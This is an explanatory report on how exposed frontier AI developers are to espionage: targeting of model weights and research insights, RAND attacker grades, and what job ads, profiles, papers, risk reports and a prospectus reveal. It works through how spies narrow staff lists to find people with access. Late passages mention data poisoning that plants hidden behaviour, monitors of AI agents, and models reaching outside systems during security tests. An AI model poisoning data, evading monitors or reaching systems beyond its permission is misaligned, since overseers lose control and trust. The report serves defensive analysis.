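# How exposed frontier AI developers are to reconnaissance and targeted espionage

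## What would a spy want from an AI company, and how would they go about it?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence models. These models cost a great deal to make and very little to copy, which attracts foreign intelligence services, commercial rivals and ordinary criminals. Espionage against such a company may involve a computer break-in, a bribe, a planted employee or a friendly conversation at a conference. It often starts with lawful reading about who works there and on what. Counterintelligence is the work of detecting, obstructing and misleading an adversary's spies.

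Model weights and algorithmic insights stand out among the secrets a spy might seek. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. Because the two take different forms, a company can guard its weights well and still lose its insights.

### Why one file can be worth a training run

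A language model predicts what comes next in a text. It turns the text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them together with billions or trillions of stored numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on releasing AI models to the public, defines weights in lay terms as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. The weights start out random, so the model's first predictions are gibberish. During training, the developer shows the model enormous quantities of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the predictions a little better. Once training ends, the weights contain what the model has learned, and they are stored in a set of files.

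A thief who copies that file avoids the high cost of making it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American policy research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts the cost of a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing power, data and engineering. Even these sums can understate what a thief saves, because a long series of experiments precedes the final training run. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final run of its V3 model and noted that the figure left out earlier research. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

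According to RAND, the thief also needs the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is the structure of the calculation into which the weights fit, and an attacker may be able to work it out from the weights. The computing power costs real money, though little compared with training. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, notes that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models) for that model. A state can find such a machine without much trouble, but an amateur would have to rent one or sell the weights to somebody better equipped.

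Stealing a model's weights also frees the thief from the developer's rules. A company that sells access to a model can watch how customers use it and cut them off, but it can't do this to someone running a stolen copy. Many of a model's safeguards are in the weights, so whoever has the file can remove them, according to *AI Security Priorities*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves would face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that now push companies towards careful release.

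The weights' size gives them some protection. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, fills two terabytes. That would fit on a portable drive, but sending it over a network takes time and leaves traces. RAND chose to study weights partly because their bulk makes theft easier to notice or prevent.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Algorithmic insights have no such protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, use the term to cover new model designs, recipes for cleaning training data, methods of refining a model after its main training, and tricks that make a finished model cheaper to run. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a company with a year's worth of unpublished ideas needs about a third as much computing power as its rivals to reach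 the same performance.

A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are spread across source code, design documents, chat channels, slides, whiteboards and the memories of staff, and the same insight is often in several of these places. Insights range in size from a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code to an idea that can be explained in a short conversation. Participants in the study's workshop said that an idea as compact as the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design on which today's language models rest, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Knowing which ideas failed is also valuable, because it saves a rival from trying them.

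Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that determine how hard an insight is to protect: its size, how many people need it for their work, the medium it exists in, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. For example, a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign in the product, whereas the idea of a model that reasons at length before answering became obvious as soon as such a model went on sale.

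Whether a spy would rather steal model weights or research insights depends on the spy's employer. Weights provide an immediate capability without any further research. An insight is useful only to someone with the chips, data and good engineers to apply it, but it then improves every later model as well. The example in the RAND study is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Stealing this technique before it was published would not have provided a working model, but it would have let the thief make every later model more usable. A government with a strong AI industry therefore has reason to want insights most, while a group with little technical depth would do better with weights.

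That distinction may not last. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is written chiefly for a company about to automate its own AI research, and anyone who stole the weights of a model that can do such research would also gain a source of new insights. Besides weights and research, the standard lists a model's inputs and outputs as assets worth protecting. Inputs matter because an adversary who tampers with training data can plant hidden behaviour. Outputs matter because an adversary can train another model on them, a technique called distillation, and so copy the original's abilities without taking its weights.

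### The stages of an operation

Security specialists call the sequence of an attacker's actions a cyber kill chain. Versions differ, but five stages are enough to describe espionage against a company: reconnaissance, choice of target, approach, access and exfiltration. Each stage depends on information, and good information from an earlier stage makes the later ones easier.

Reconnaissance means gathering information about a target before acting against it. Much of it is open-source intelligence, which is drawn from material anyone may lawfully see, such as job advertisements, papers and public records. The questions at this stage are broad: what the company has that is worth stealing, where it keeps it, how it organises its teams and which suppliers it depends on. Reading public material takes few resources, and the company will rarely notice because the reader doesn't need to access its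 systems.

The spy then has to choose a target, and it helps to know who can reach the secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an imaginary company whose training team has found a cheap recipe for building models. In the most careless version, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and a spy who breaks into any one of their accounts has it. In a stricter version, the training team shares the recipe only with those who need it. A spy who breaks into a data specialist's account then gets a summary at most, and must find out who belongs to the training team. In the strictest version, even the data specialist does not know who works on the recipe.

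A rough calculation shows how much that knowledge helps a spy. In a company of 2,000 people, 20 of whom can access the weights, a spy who picks names at random will need about a hundred attempts, on average, to reach one of the 20. If public profiles narrow the field to 200 people, including all 20, the average falls to about ten. If employees report one suspicious approach in twenty, the chance that no approach is reported is about 60 per cent after ten attempts and less than 1 per cent after a hundred. These numbers are invented, but in general a better list of names saves the spy effort and reduces the risk of discovery even more.

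The approach is the first contact with the target. It may be a spear-phishing message (a deceptive message written for a particular person to gain access to their device or account), a job offer, an introduction at a conference or a probe of a supplier's software. To avoid suspicion, the spy needs to know what the target would find normal. A researcher who gets technical questions from strangers every week has little reason to suspect one more, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the open culture of AI research makes researchers easier to deceive. Remote work also gives colleagues fewer chances to ask each other in passing whether a message was genuine.

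In the access stage, the spy moves from a first foothold to the secret itself. A compromised laptop rarely holds what the spy came for, so an operation usually uses several techniques in sequence. Knowing how the company works internally reduces the searching that exposes intruders. Tools matter more here than at earlier stages. RAND stresses that states reuse intrusion tools across many operations, so one more operation costs far less than an outsider would estimate by adding up the price of every part.

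To steal weights, a spy has to move terabytes out of the company's systems, a step called exfiltration, and needs to know what any monitoring would catch. To steal an insight, the spy may only need to remember it. If a spy draws a researcher into explaining a method over dinner, a technique known as elicitation, the operation ends at the approach stage and leaves no computer record.

### Five grades of attacker, five levels of defence

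How far an adversary can get through these stages depends on its resources. RAND sorts operations into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to withstand it. The figures are rough ceilings for a single operation.

| Grade | People, time and budget | Starting position | Matching level of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited security expertise, several days, $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1: likely to thwart amateur attempts |
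| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2: likely to thwart most such efforts |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far less | Major infrastructure but no access; the insider has legitimate access | SL3: likely to thwart syndicates or insiders |
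| OC4: standard operations of leading cyber powers | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | SL4: likely to thwart most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly thwart most such operations |

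An OC4 operation has ten times the people and budget of an OC3 operation, but the bigger difference is that a state backs it. It can use human intelligence officers and people trained for physical entry as well as hackers. It also has legal cover and can intercept communications at the network level. An OC3 syndicate has skill and money but lacks these advantages.

The main difference between OC4 and OC5 is priority. The most capable states can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, so the same intelligence service may be either kind of attacker depending on how much it wants the target. An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget and ten times the people of an OC4 operation, and its expertise is ahead of anything defenders can read about. RAND is also more cautious about SL5, describing SL1 to SL4 systems as ones that "can likely thwart" their attackers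 but an SL5 system as one for which a developer could plausibly make that claim. Thiergart and colleagues, whose SL5 Task Force brings together security staff from AI companies and former officials, want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

An insider is someone whose job gives them legitimate access, whether they act for themselves or for others. RAND puts insiders in the same grade as criminal gangs, OC3, because defending against either takes a similar investment, although a disgruntled researcher has little in common with a gang. The grades are cumulative, so each includes the abilities of those below it. A state that recruits an employee therefore combines the insider's access with its own resources, and a company's plans for lone insiders at OC3 do not cover that threat.

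Each level comes with a benchmark list of protective measures, from multifactor login at the lowest level to isolated, shielded facilities at the highest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up a separate set of levels for insights, in addition to the one for weights. A company that thinks its weights are the likelier target might sensibly aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

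### How RAND reached its judgements

The 2024 study draws mainly on interviews with 32 people: six government specialists in information security, six prominent figures in the security industry, fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. From these interviews and published cases, the researchers compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct methods that help an attacker reach and steal model weights, in nine categories. They included a method if they found a real case of its use, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

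They then scored each method from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker. The score reflects how likely a single operation of that grade would be to succeed with the method against an average technology company with SL1 defences. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. The published figure is a rounded centre of opinion rather than a true average, and the researchers overrode opinions that documented cases contradicted. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the work by the security company Irregular, shows that one of the authors, Dan Lahav, is the company's chief executive. He therefore has a commercial interest in the subject.

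The 2026 study applied this framework to insights. It lists 44 methods, of which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 38 as inherited and six as new. The inherited methods don't exactly match the 2024 list, because password cracking and distillation have entries only in 2024 and seduction has its own entry only in 2026. Five of the new methods are ways to obtain information small enough to see or hear: elicitation, shoulder surfing, the risk from former employees, and surveillance from outside and from inside a building. The sixth is data poisoning that makes a model leak secrets later.

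Twenty experts took part, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely, and the team held eight follow-up interviews. The experts were mostly from security, with four security engineers, four security leaders, three specialists in human intelligence (the collection of secrets through people), three in hardware security, two managers of security products, and one specialist each in supply chains, radio attacks, AI research and AI safety. Before the workshop they filled in worksheets that asked whether each method was feasible for each grade of attacker and whether the proposed defences would work.

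Participants rated human intelligence, and weaknesses in the defender's personnel and procedures, as highly feasible routes for every grade of attacker from OC1 to OC5. Methods within an amateur's reach included using exposed passwords and keys, exploiting misconfigured systems or former staff, deceiving employees, and tampering with shared software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say these methods succeed mainly because the defender makes mistakes, so the attacker needs little skill.

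Because the grades are cumulative, a method open to an amateur is open to everyone else too, so the whole finding depends on the claim about OC1. That claim is easy to believe for exposed passwords or a careless former employee, but much harder to believe for human intelligence as a whole, which includes training an agent and getting them hired (candidate placement). The study calls this method costly, and nobody does it in a few days on $1,000. The finding is best read as being about the cheaper methods of human intelligence, such as asking questions and exploiting carelessness, where a state's advantage over an amateur is patience and manpower.

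The 2024 and 2026 scores measure different things. In 2024, a 5 meant a high likelihood of success. In 2026, the experts answered yes or no, and the researchers combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score in 2026 therefore reflects how many experts thought a method possible, not how often it would work. Twenty experts could all agree that a phone call might extract a secret while believing that it fails nine times in ten. The report refers readers to Appendix D for the full scores, but that appendix covers compartmentalisation and the list of tables contains no table of scores, so outsiders cannot check how strongly the panel rated any single method.

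Expert panels are useful for finding routes that a company has overlooked and for drawing on experience that secrecy keeps out of print. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public, so a count of published cases would miss much of the danger. The same secrecy means nobody can check the experts' estimates against a full record, and the 2024 interviewees agreed least about the strongest attackers, OC4 and OC5.

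Experts' judgements also depend on their backgrounds. In the 2026 study, some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential. A panel with a different mix might have defined the upper levels differently. The 2026 study is also not an independent check on the 2024 one, because it shares that study's framework and two of its authors, Sella Nevo and Henry Alexander Bradley. The agreement on human intelligence does carry some weight, because the concern was widely shared even though only three of the twenty participants specialised in it.

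Neither study scores reconnaissance separately. Both list only methods that directly bring an attacker closer to the weights or the insights, and treat preparatory work as part of the wider kill chain. The panels' ratings therefore don't measure how much easier reconnaissance makes an operation.

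## What do job advertisements and professional profiles reveal?

Job advertisements and professional profiles rarely contain secrets, but spies read them to work out where the secrets are likely to be and who works near them. Anyone can read them, because companies have to describe jobs to fill them and people describe their own work to find new jobs.

### What an advertisement gives away

The tools a company uses are the easiest thing to learn, because employers usually name the systems they want someone to run. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, covers advertisements from six Chinese developers. ByteDance wanted an engineer to speed up its models with CUDA, the programming software for Nvidia's chips, so it evidently still ran models on those chips. In another advertisement it gave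 priority to candidates who knew two Chinese makes of chip, so it was also looking at alternatives.

Job postings and résumés can also reveal which security products a company uses. MITRE ATT&CK's *Gather Victim Host Information* (2020) lists both among the sources adversaries use to learn what software a target runs, including its antivirus and the systems that collect its security logs. MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' methods, which the American non-profit MITRE compiles from real cases and which security teams use to check their defences.

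Advertisements also show how a company divides its work. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) read the March 2026 vacancies of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind for *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* They learned from Anthropic's vacancies that one team both builds the simulated environments in which models are trained and deals with outside vendors, and that external firms design the cooling and mechanical systems of its data centres. The use of outside firms would interest a spy, because a supplier may be easier to break into than the company itself.

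Details in job advertisements can reveal unannounced products. OpenAI had 15 open roles for a consumer device. One involved camera software for a battery-powered portable product, another involved running models on the device itself, and a third mentioned custom chips. Denain and Hutcheson concluded that OpenAI was developing something like a portable device with a camera and its own AI chip. Another 21 roles, about 3 per cent of the company's listings, were for its chip-design programme.

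A vacancy can also point to a gap in security staffing. In May 2024, Axios reported in *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* that OpenAI had just advertised for an insider-risk investigator. OpenAI's *Insider Risk Investigator* advertisement describes the job as analysing and responding to anomalous activity. The company has also sought a security engineer for insider threats and, in its *Insider Risk Detection Engineer* listing, someone to help close "visibility gaps" in its monitoring of devices, login systems and collaboration tools. These advertisements show a hostile reader that OpenAI worries about insiders and that its monitoring is incomplete, but both are true of any large company. They don't reveal where any particular gap is, or whether the new hire will found a team, enlarge one or replace somebody who left.

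Job advertisements reveal staffing gaps more clearly when a reader reads them alongside other public facts. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who leads its work on severe risks from its own models. SiliconANGLE (2025) combined the advertisement with the known career moves of the executives who had overseen that work, and reported that the post had lacked a dedicated permanent holder. That gap concerns model safety more than model theft, but a reader could trace a gap in a security post the same way.

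Anthropic's descriptions of posts dealing with dangerous subjects name the exact harm because the company could not otherwise recruit the right people, a spokesperson told Axios for *Help wanted* (2026). Companies also lose control of advertisements once they publish them, because investors and recruitment sites carry copies. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* pages include a daily archive of what OpenAI and Anthropic have advertised, so a reader can see past openings as well as current ones.

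### What a profile adds

Unlike a job advertisement, a profile on a network such as LinkedIn names the person who holds a role. It usually gives a job title, a start date, earlier employers and links to colleagues, which are useful both to recruiters and to people posing as recruiters. The title suggests what the person has access to, and the start date shows who may be too new to know what a normal request looks like. A past employer gives a stranger a plausible reason to write. Links between colleagues show who works with whom, which helps anyone who wants to impersonate one of them.

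Signs of discontent are harder to read. A marker that someone is open to offers, a run of short jobs or the departure of most of a team may suggest that a person would listen to an approach. But people update their profiles after a promotion as well as before a resignation, and contented staff also like to know their market value. People are more likely to complain openly under a pseudonym. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, after names and links were removed from the forum biographies. All 987 people had publicly linked the two accounts at some point, so people who carefully keep their identities separate may be harder to match.

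Defenders have long recognised these sources, and MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue lists them in its reconnaissance category. The entry *Search Open Websites/Domains* (2020) covers sites with information about hiring, and its sub-entry on social media covers employees' roles, locations and interests. According to another entry, *Gather Victim Org Information* (2020), a person's role can show what data and resources they have access to.

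The catalogue's cases under these entries include the hacking group Volt Typhoon, which identified key network and IT staff before breaking into their organisations, and the extortion group LAPSUS$, which gathered detailed knowledge of a target's team structure. MITRE ATT&CK's *Gather Victim Identity Information* (2020) adds Operation Wocao, whose hackers chose people by their roles and privileges, and Star Blizzard, a group that researched its targets' interests and professional contacts. The entries are short and seldom establish which website the attackers read, but they show that attackers choose people by what those people can access. Public profiles are one place to find that out, and MITRE warns that a company can do little to stop attackers from gathering such information.

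### How much can outsiders infer?

Job advertisements can reveal a good deal about a company's overall strategy. Wu and colleagues found that the vacancies of the Chinese developer Z.ai leaned towards selling to businesses, while those of its rival MiniMax leaned towards marketing and were spread across many foreign cities. The companies' accounts are consistent with this. MiniMax earned 73 per cent of its 2025 revenue abroad, against 9.8 per cent for Z.ai, and most of Z.ai's revenue came from running models on its customers' own machines. Wu and colleagues could not tell from the advertisements how much computing power any company had, or whether it rented any abroad.

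Job advertisements also give a distorted picture of hiring. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026), a study of the American privacy workforce, repeats an older warning that advertisements can overrepresent highly skilled occupations and may not reflect who gets hired. Denain and Hutcheson make a similar point about AI companies, where one listing may lead to ten hires or none.

Public profiles can also be used to find particular people within a company. Fire, Puzis and Elovici crawled public Facebook pages in 2012 for *Organization Mining Using Online Social Networks* (2013). They found 17,093 people who listed one of six technology companies as their employer, and 262,780 friendships between them. They then tried to identify managers from the pattern of friendships alone. One of their measures, closeness, ranks people by how few steps separate them from everyone else in the network. On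 average, 76 per cent of the 20 people who ranked highest at each company were managers. Of the 85 managers this measure identified, 34 had not stated their position on Facebook, and the researchers confirmed their positions from LinkedIn and other public pages.

Among the people whose jobs the researchers could establish, 31 per cent were managers, so the method did about two and a half times as well as chance. Results varied greatly between companies. At one of the largest, all 20 of the top-ranked people were managers. At the smallest, 30 per cent of the top-ranked people were managers, against 24 per cent of everyone whose job was known. None of the researchers' eight classifiers was more accurate at that company than labelling everybody a non-manager. Friendships are also only a loose guide to working relationships. When the researchers divided one corporation's network into four clusters,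 one was an amateur sports team.

*Panning for Gold*, by Edwards, Larson and colleagues, came closer to a spy's problem of finding a few relevant people in a crowd. The researchers first interviewed six professional testers, whom companies allow to break in by deceiving staff. The testers regarded a name with a job title, and the person's position in the company, as necessary for an attack by email, by telephone or in person. The researchers then took 3,753 Twitter accounts with links to 17 law firms. Using the firms' published staff lists, they could confirm that only 20 of the accounts belonged to employees. Their program found 90 per cent of the 20, and 58 per cent of the accounts it flagged were correct matches, which implies about 18 correct out of roughly 31 flagged. An account picked at random had a 0.5 per cent chance of belonging to a confirmed employee.

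There were only 20 employees to find, so a few more mistakes would have changed those percentages a lot. The researchers then ran the program on 13 water, gas and power companies. It narrowed 15,551 linked profiles to 128 apparent employees and found enough material for a targeted approach at every company but one. The researchers did not check the 128 against staff lists. If the program was as accurate as it had been with the law firms, more than 50 were not employees.

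The largest count comes from *Plenty of Phish in the Sea* (Urban, Große-Kampmann and colleagues, 2020), which covered 27 companies, two government agencies and a non-profit. The researchers searched nearly five million web pages, 271,124 documents, social media and an index of past data breaches, and identified 18,873 employees. For 5,910 of them, at 25 of the 30 organisations, the search found seven to 15 attributes that could help someone write a convincing phishing message, such as their supervisor's name, the focus of their work or the software they used. Another 878 people exposed 24 to 28 attributes.

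Urban and colleagues give the 5,910 as 62 per cent of employees, but that percentage fits a base of about 9,500 people. The 5,910 are 31 per cent of everyone they identified, and for most of the employees they found only a name and an email address. Some of the attributes came from breaches at other services where staff had registered with a work address, and editing a profile would not remove those. The study also measures what attackers could find, not what they use. Of the 93 reports on real hacking campaigns that the researchers read, 91 per cent had nothing on reconnaissance.

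### How harmless facts add up

Urban and colleagues observe that each piece of such data is probably harmless by itself, but that the pieces reveal something when combined. Security specialists call this aggregation. Suppose a company names its storage software in a job advertisement, an engineer lists the same software on a profile, and a conference programme names that engineer's team. None of these discloses a secret, but someone who has read all three knows roughly who looks after the stored files.

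An example with invented figures shows how much job advertisements can help a spy find people with access to model weights. Suppose a company has 4,000 staff, of whom 80 can reach the weights, so a name picked at random has a 2 per cent chance of being useful. The spy uses the advertisements to describe the kind of role that would need access. The description fits 60 per cent of the 80 people with access, or 48 people, and 3 per cent of the other 3,920, or about 118. The spy now has a list of about 166 names, of whom 48, or 29 per cent, can reach the weights.

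The description narrows the search because it fits people with access 20 times as often as it fits everyone else. A spy choosing people at random would have to try about 50 on average before reaching one with access, compared with three or four from the list. The result depends far more on how rarely the description fits people without access than on how often it fits people with access, as a few variations show.

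| Fits those with access | Fits everyone else | Names on the list | Of whom have access | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 166 | 48 | 29% |
| 60% | 1% | 87 | 48 | 55% |
| 60% | 10% | 440 | 48 | 11% |
| 45% | 3% | 154 | 36 | 23% |

A second clue can narrow the list further, but adding clues that all point to the same job, such as infrastructure engineer, soon stops helping. If a certain skill appears on the profiles of half the people with access and a tenth of everyone else, and is unrelated to the first description, filtering for it leaves 24 people with access and about 12 others, so two in three names are right. Clues are seldom so independent. The 118 wrong names are on the list because their jobs resemble the right ones, so these people are probably more likely than others to have the skill. If 40 per cent of them list it, 24 right names and 47 wrong ones remain, and the share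 of right names rises only from 29 to 34 per cent.

Each filter also removes people who do have access, 56 of the 80 by this point, but this matters little to a spy who needs only one of them.

Searching job advertisements and professional profiles for useful information takes much less patience than it once did. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a classifier that picked out AI development jobs from 16 years of American advertisements. Attackers have also begun to use AI agents for parts of their reconnaissance.

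### Where the inference breaks down

The example depends entirely on the figures of 60 and 3 per cent, which nobody outside a company can measure. Some people leave old jobs on their profiles for months, and others write one vague line or have no profile. In the study by Fire and colleagues, only 28 per cent of the employees gave even part of their work history on Facebook. The share is surely higher on LinkedIn, which is designed for listing work history, but staff who handle sensitive systems have the most reason to be brief.

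Job titles can also be a poor guide to access. Several AI developers call most of their engineers and researchers "member of technical staff", so the title doesn't show which systems a person can use. If the spy's description relies on such a title, it may fit 10 per cent of the people without access instead of 3 per cent, and the share of matches who have access falls to 11 per cent. Permissions can also differ from what a job description suggests. A researcher whose profile mentions training the company's largest model may have lost access when the project ended, while someone on the IT help desk whose profile mentions no models may be able to reset the login of a person who has access.

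A spy who knows which employees have access must still obtain it. Suppose that one in ten approaches to people with access gives the spy a foothold on the person's laptop or account. An approach to a random employee then has a 0.2 per cent chance of producing a foothold, and an approach to someone on the list has a chance of about 3 per cent. The list makes success about fifteen times more likely, but about 97 in a hundred approaches still fail. A spy who gains a foothold must then get past any further checks that protect the weights and move terabytes of data.

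The list is most useful to a spy when the company has divided its systems well, because otherwise the spy can start with anyone who is careless. It is less useful when fewer people have access. If 20 people instead of 80 could reach the weights, 131 people would fit the same description, and 12 of them (9 per cent) would have access.

### Which exposures matter for weight theft?

The most serious exposures connect a named person with the systems that hold the weights or control access to them. Such people include the engineers who run storage and computing clusters, the administrators who grant permissions and the support staff who can reset a login. In MITRE's catalogue, for example, Volt Typhoon looked for key network and IT staff. A profile in which an engineer describes the exact system they administer does more harm than a dozen advertisements for engineers, because it identifies a person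 as well as a role. Descriptions of work with outside suppliers are almost as serious when they name the supplier and the systems it can access.

Naming security products poses a moderate risk because it can help a spy guess what the monitoring would catch. But a product name does not reveal how the company has set it up, and an old advertisement may describe a system the company no longer uses. Evidence of gaps in security staffing is even less useful to a spy unless it is recent and specific. For example, knowing that OpenAI wanted an insider-risk investigator in 2024 would be of almost no help to a thief today.

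Much of what Epoch AI's researchers extracted is of little use to a spy, though it may be useful to competitors and investors. Someone trying to steal model weights gains nothing from OpenAI's plans for a camera or the growing share of sales jobs at Anthropic. The brand of chip a company uses matters mainly to someone who already has the weights and needs to run them. Job locations do little to narrow the search, since about 85 per cent of the vacancies at the four leading American developers are in San Francisco. Wyrich and Montgomery (2025), in *What's in a Software Engineering Job Posting?*, read 100 advertisements from 100 companies and found that employers also describe their culture, their priorities and the support they offer. An impostor might copy the tone, but could also get it from any company's public website.

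A spy who wants algorithmic insights would instead look first for researchers. The most useful detail on a profile is then the problem someone works on, since only a handful of colleagues may know an unpublished method. Researchers have strong reasons to make that detail public, because their reputations depend on others knowing what they work on.

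## What do papers, safety reports, company filings and public records reveal?

Anyone can read a published method without having to steal it, so AI companies decide before publication which methods they are willing to share. Papers also reveal incidental details, such as who worked on what and which machines they used. Companies disclose other incidental details in the safety reports, share prospectuses and building permits they produce because customers or investors expect them or the law requires them.

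### Papers and author lists

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, architecture, hardware and training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. The report also contained several pages of credits that listed staff by role, including who led the supercomputing and who built the training infrastructure. Readers could learn a good deal from these credits about who knew how to build GPT-4.

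Such credits are more reliable than the profiles people write about themselves, because the employer has approved them. They go out of date as people change jobs, but former employees still remember the work and no longer have a security team to tell about a suspicious message. DeepSeek's V3 report (2024) marks the people who have left with an asterisk in its author list.

DeepSeek was far more open than OpenAI, describing V3's architecture and training in detail and disclosing that it had used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training on a cluster of 16,384 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and sorts the stoppages by cause. Such figures can help engineers elsewhere plan their own clusters, but they are of little use to a thief, because papers rarely cover where a company keeps its weights or how it guards them.

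A lack of papers can also be revealing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. An AI researcher who used to publish every few months and then stops may be working on something the employer wants to keep secret, or may have moved into management.

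### System cards, risk reports and security frameworks

Developers publish a system card with each major model. The card reports how the model performed in tests, including tests of dangerous abilities, but seldom explains how the company built the model. A spy can use the test results to learn which model is most worth stealing.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which covers the company's models and safeguards together, lists the outside cloud services that ran its models and shows that a version for American national security work ran on classified networks. Anthropic also wrote that none of its internal models was more capable than its best public one. That would have interested a spy, who could otherwise only guess whether the company was holding back a better model.

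Anthropic has published more than most companies about how it protects its weights. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) accompanied the release of its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is Anthropic's tier of protection for models that might help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It covers both misuse by customers and theft of the weights.

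Anthropic is clearest about which attackers its security is meant to stop: criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and state-backed hackers who use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes states that target it specifically, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and any insider who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Apart from the insider exclusion, this puts the limit roughly between RAND's OC3 and OC4. Excluded attackers may still encounter the defences, but Anthropic doesn't promise to stop them.

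The descriptions of the defences themselves are less precise. Anthropic had added more than 100 controls and explained four of them in a paragraph or so each:

- Limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.
- A rule that anyone who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, which then expires.
- A block on unapproved software on staff devices.
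- Extra review of changes to sensitive code.

It summarised many of the others "at a high level", citing lack of space and their familiarity to security professionals. For example, it mentions that the company has layered office security and procedures for managing guests, as most large companies do.

Some of Anthropic's admissions reveal more than the list of controls. It called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary" and said it was still reducing the number of exceptions and bypasses to its controls. It said 5.2 per cent of its staff worked in security and "security-adjacent" roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent range its own standard had anticipated. A spy would still have to find the exceptions, as with the "visibility gaps" in OpenAI's job advertisement.

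The February 2026 report describes ten controls for weight security in a sentence or two each. The only setting it gives is that privileged cloud accounts must re-authenticate every hour. Anthropic marked where it had withheld an entire appendix and part of a note on the second-person approval rule, and gave public safety as the reason both times.

Anthropic gave much more detail about how it monitors its own AI agents. It published the share of their actions that an automated supervisor examines, the number of alarms the supervisor raises in a week and its results in trials. In one test, the supervisor caught 91 per cent of 187 simulated attacks. The company also admitted which kinds of human review were weak. Outside researchers can dispute these figures, but they have no similar figures on how the weights are protected.

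The commitments have also become less specific. Earlier editions of Anthropic's policy set out both general goals and lists of required controls for each tier. In its 2026 report, Anthropic said it had found the lists "overly rigid" and had dropped some of the requirements. The goal of protecting weights against most attackers remains. A company that frequently changes its defences has good reason to dislike a fixed list, but outsiders can judge whether it has installed a named control much more easily than whether it has met a goal.

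### What a prospectus adds

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. The prospectus must describe anything that could seriously hurt investors, and the company can be sued over what it leaves out. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, runs to 335 pages. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, 93 of them cover risks, from false job applicants to the end of humanity.

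Fear of lawsuits leads companies to write long filings with little detail. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that misbehaving models could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems". That risk applies to any company whose software is written largely by AI, and the warning doesn't indicate whether models have done this. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls such filings mostly repetitious boilerplate, though he thinks some parts still matter.

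EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it had put off the first main stage of training for a new model while it strengthened its safeguards against theft of the weights. The reported passage doesn't name the safeguards, but it shows that the company thought its earlier protection fell short of what the next model needed. The delay is also better evidence that Anthropic takes theft seriously than a list of controls would be, because losing more than a month is a serious setback when rivals are close behind. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) adds that the company disclosed incidents in which its models reached outside systems during security tests.

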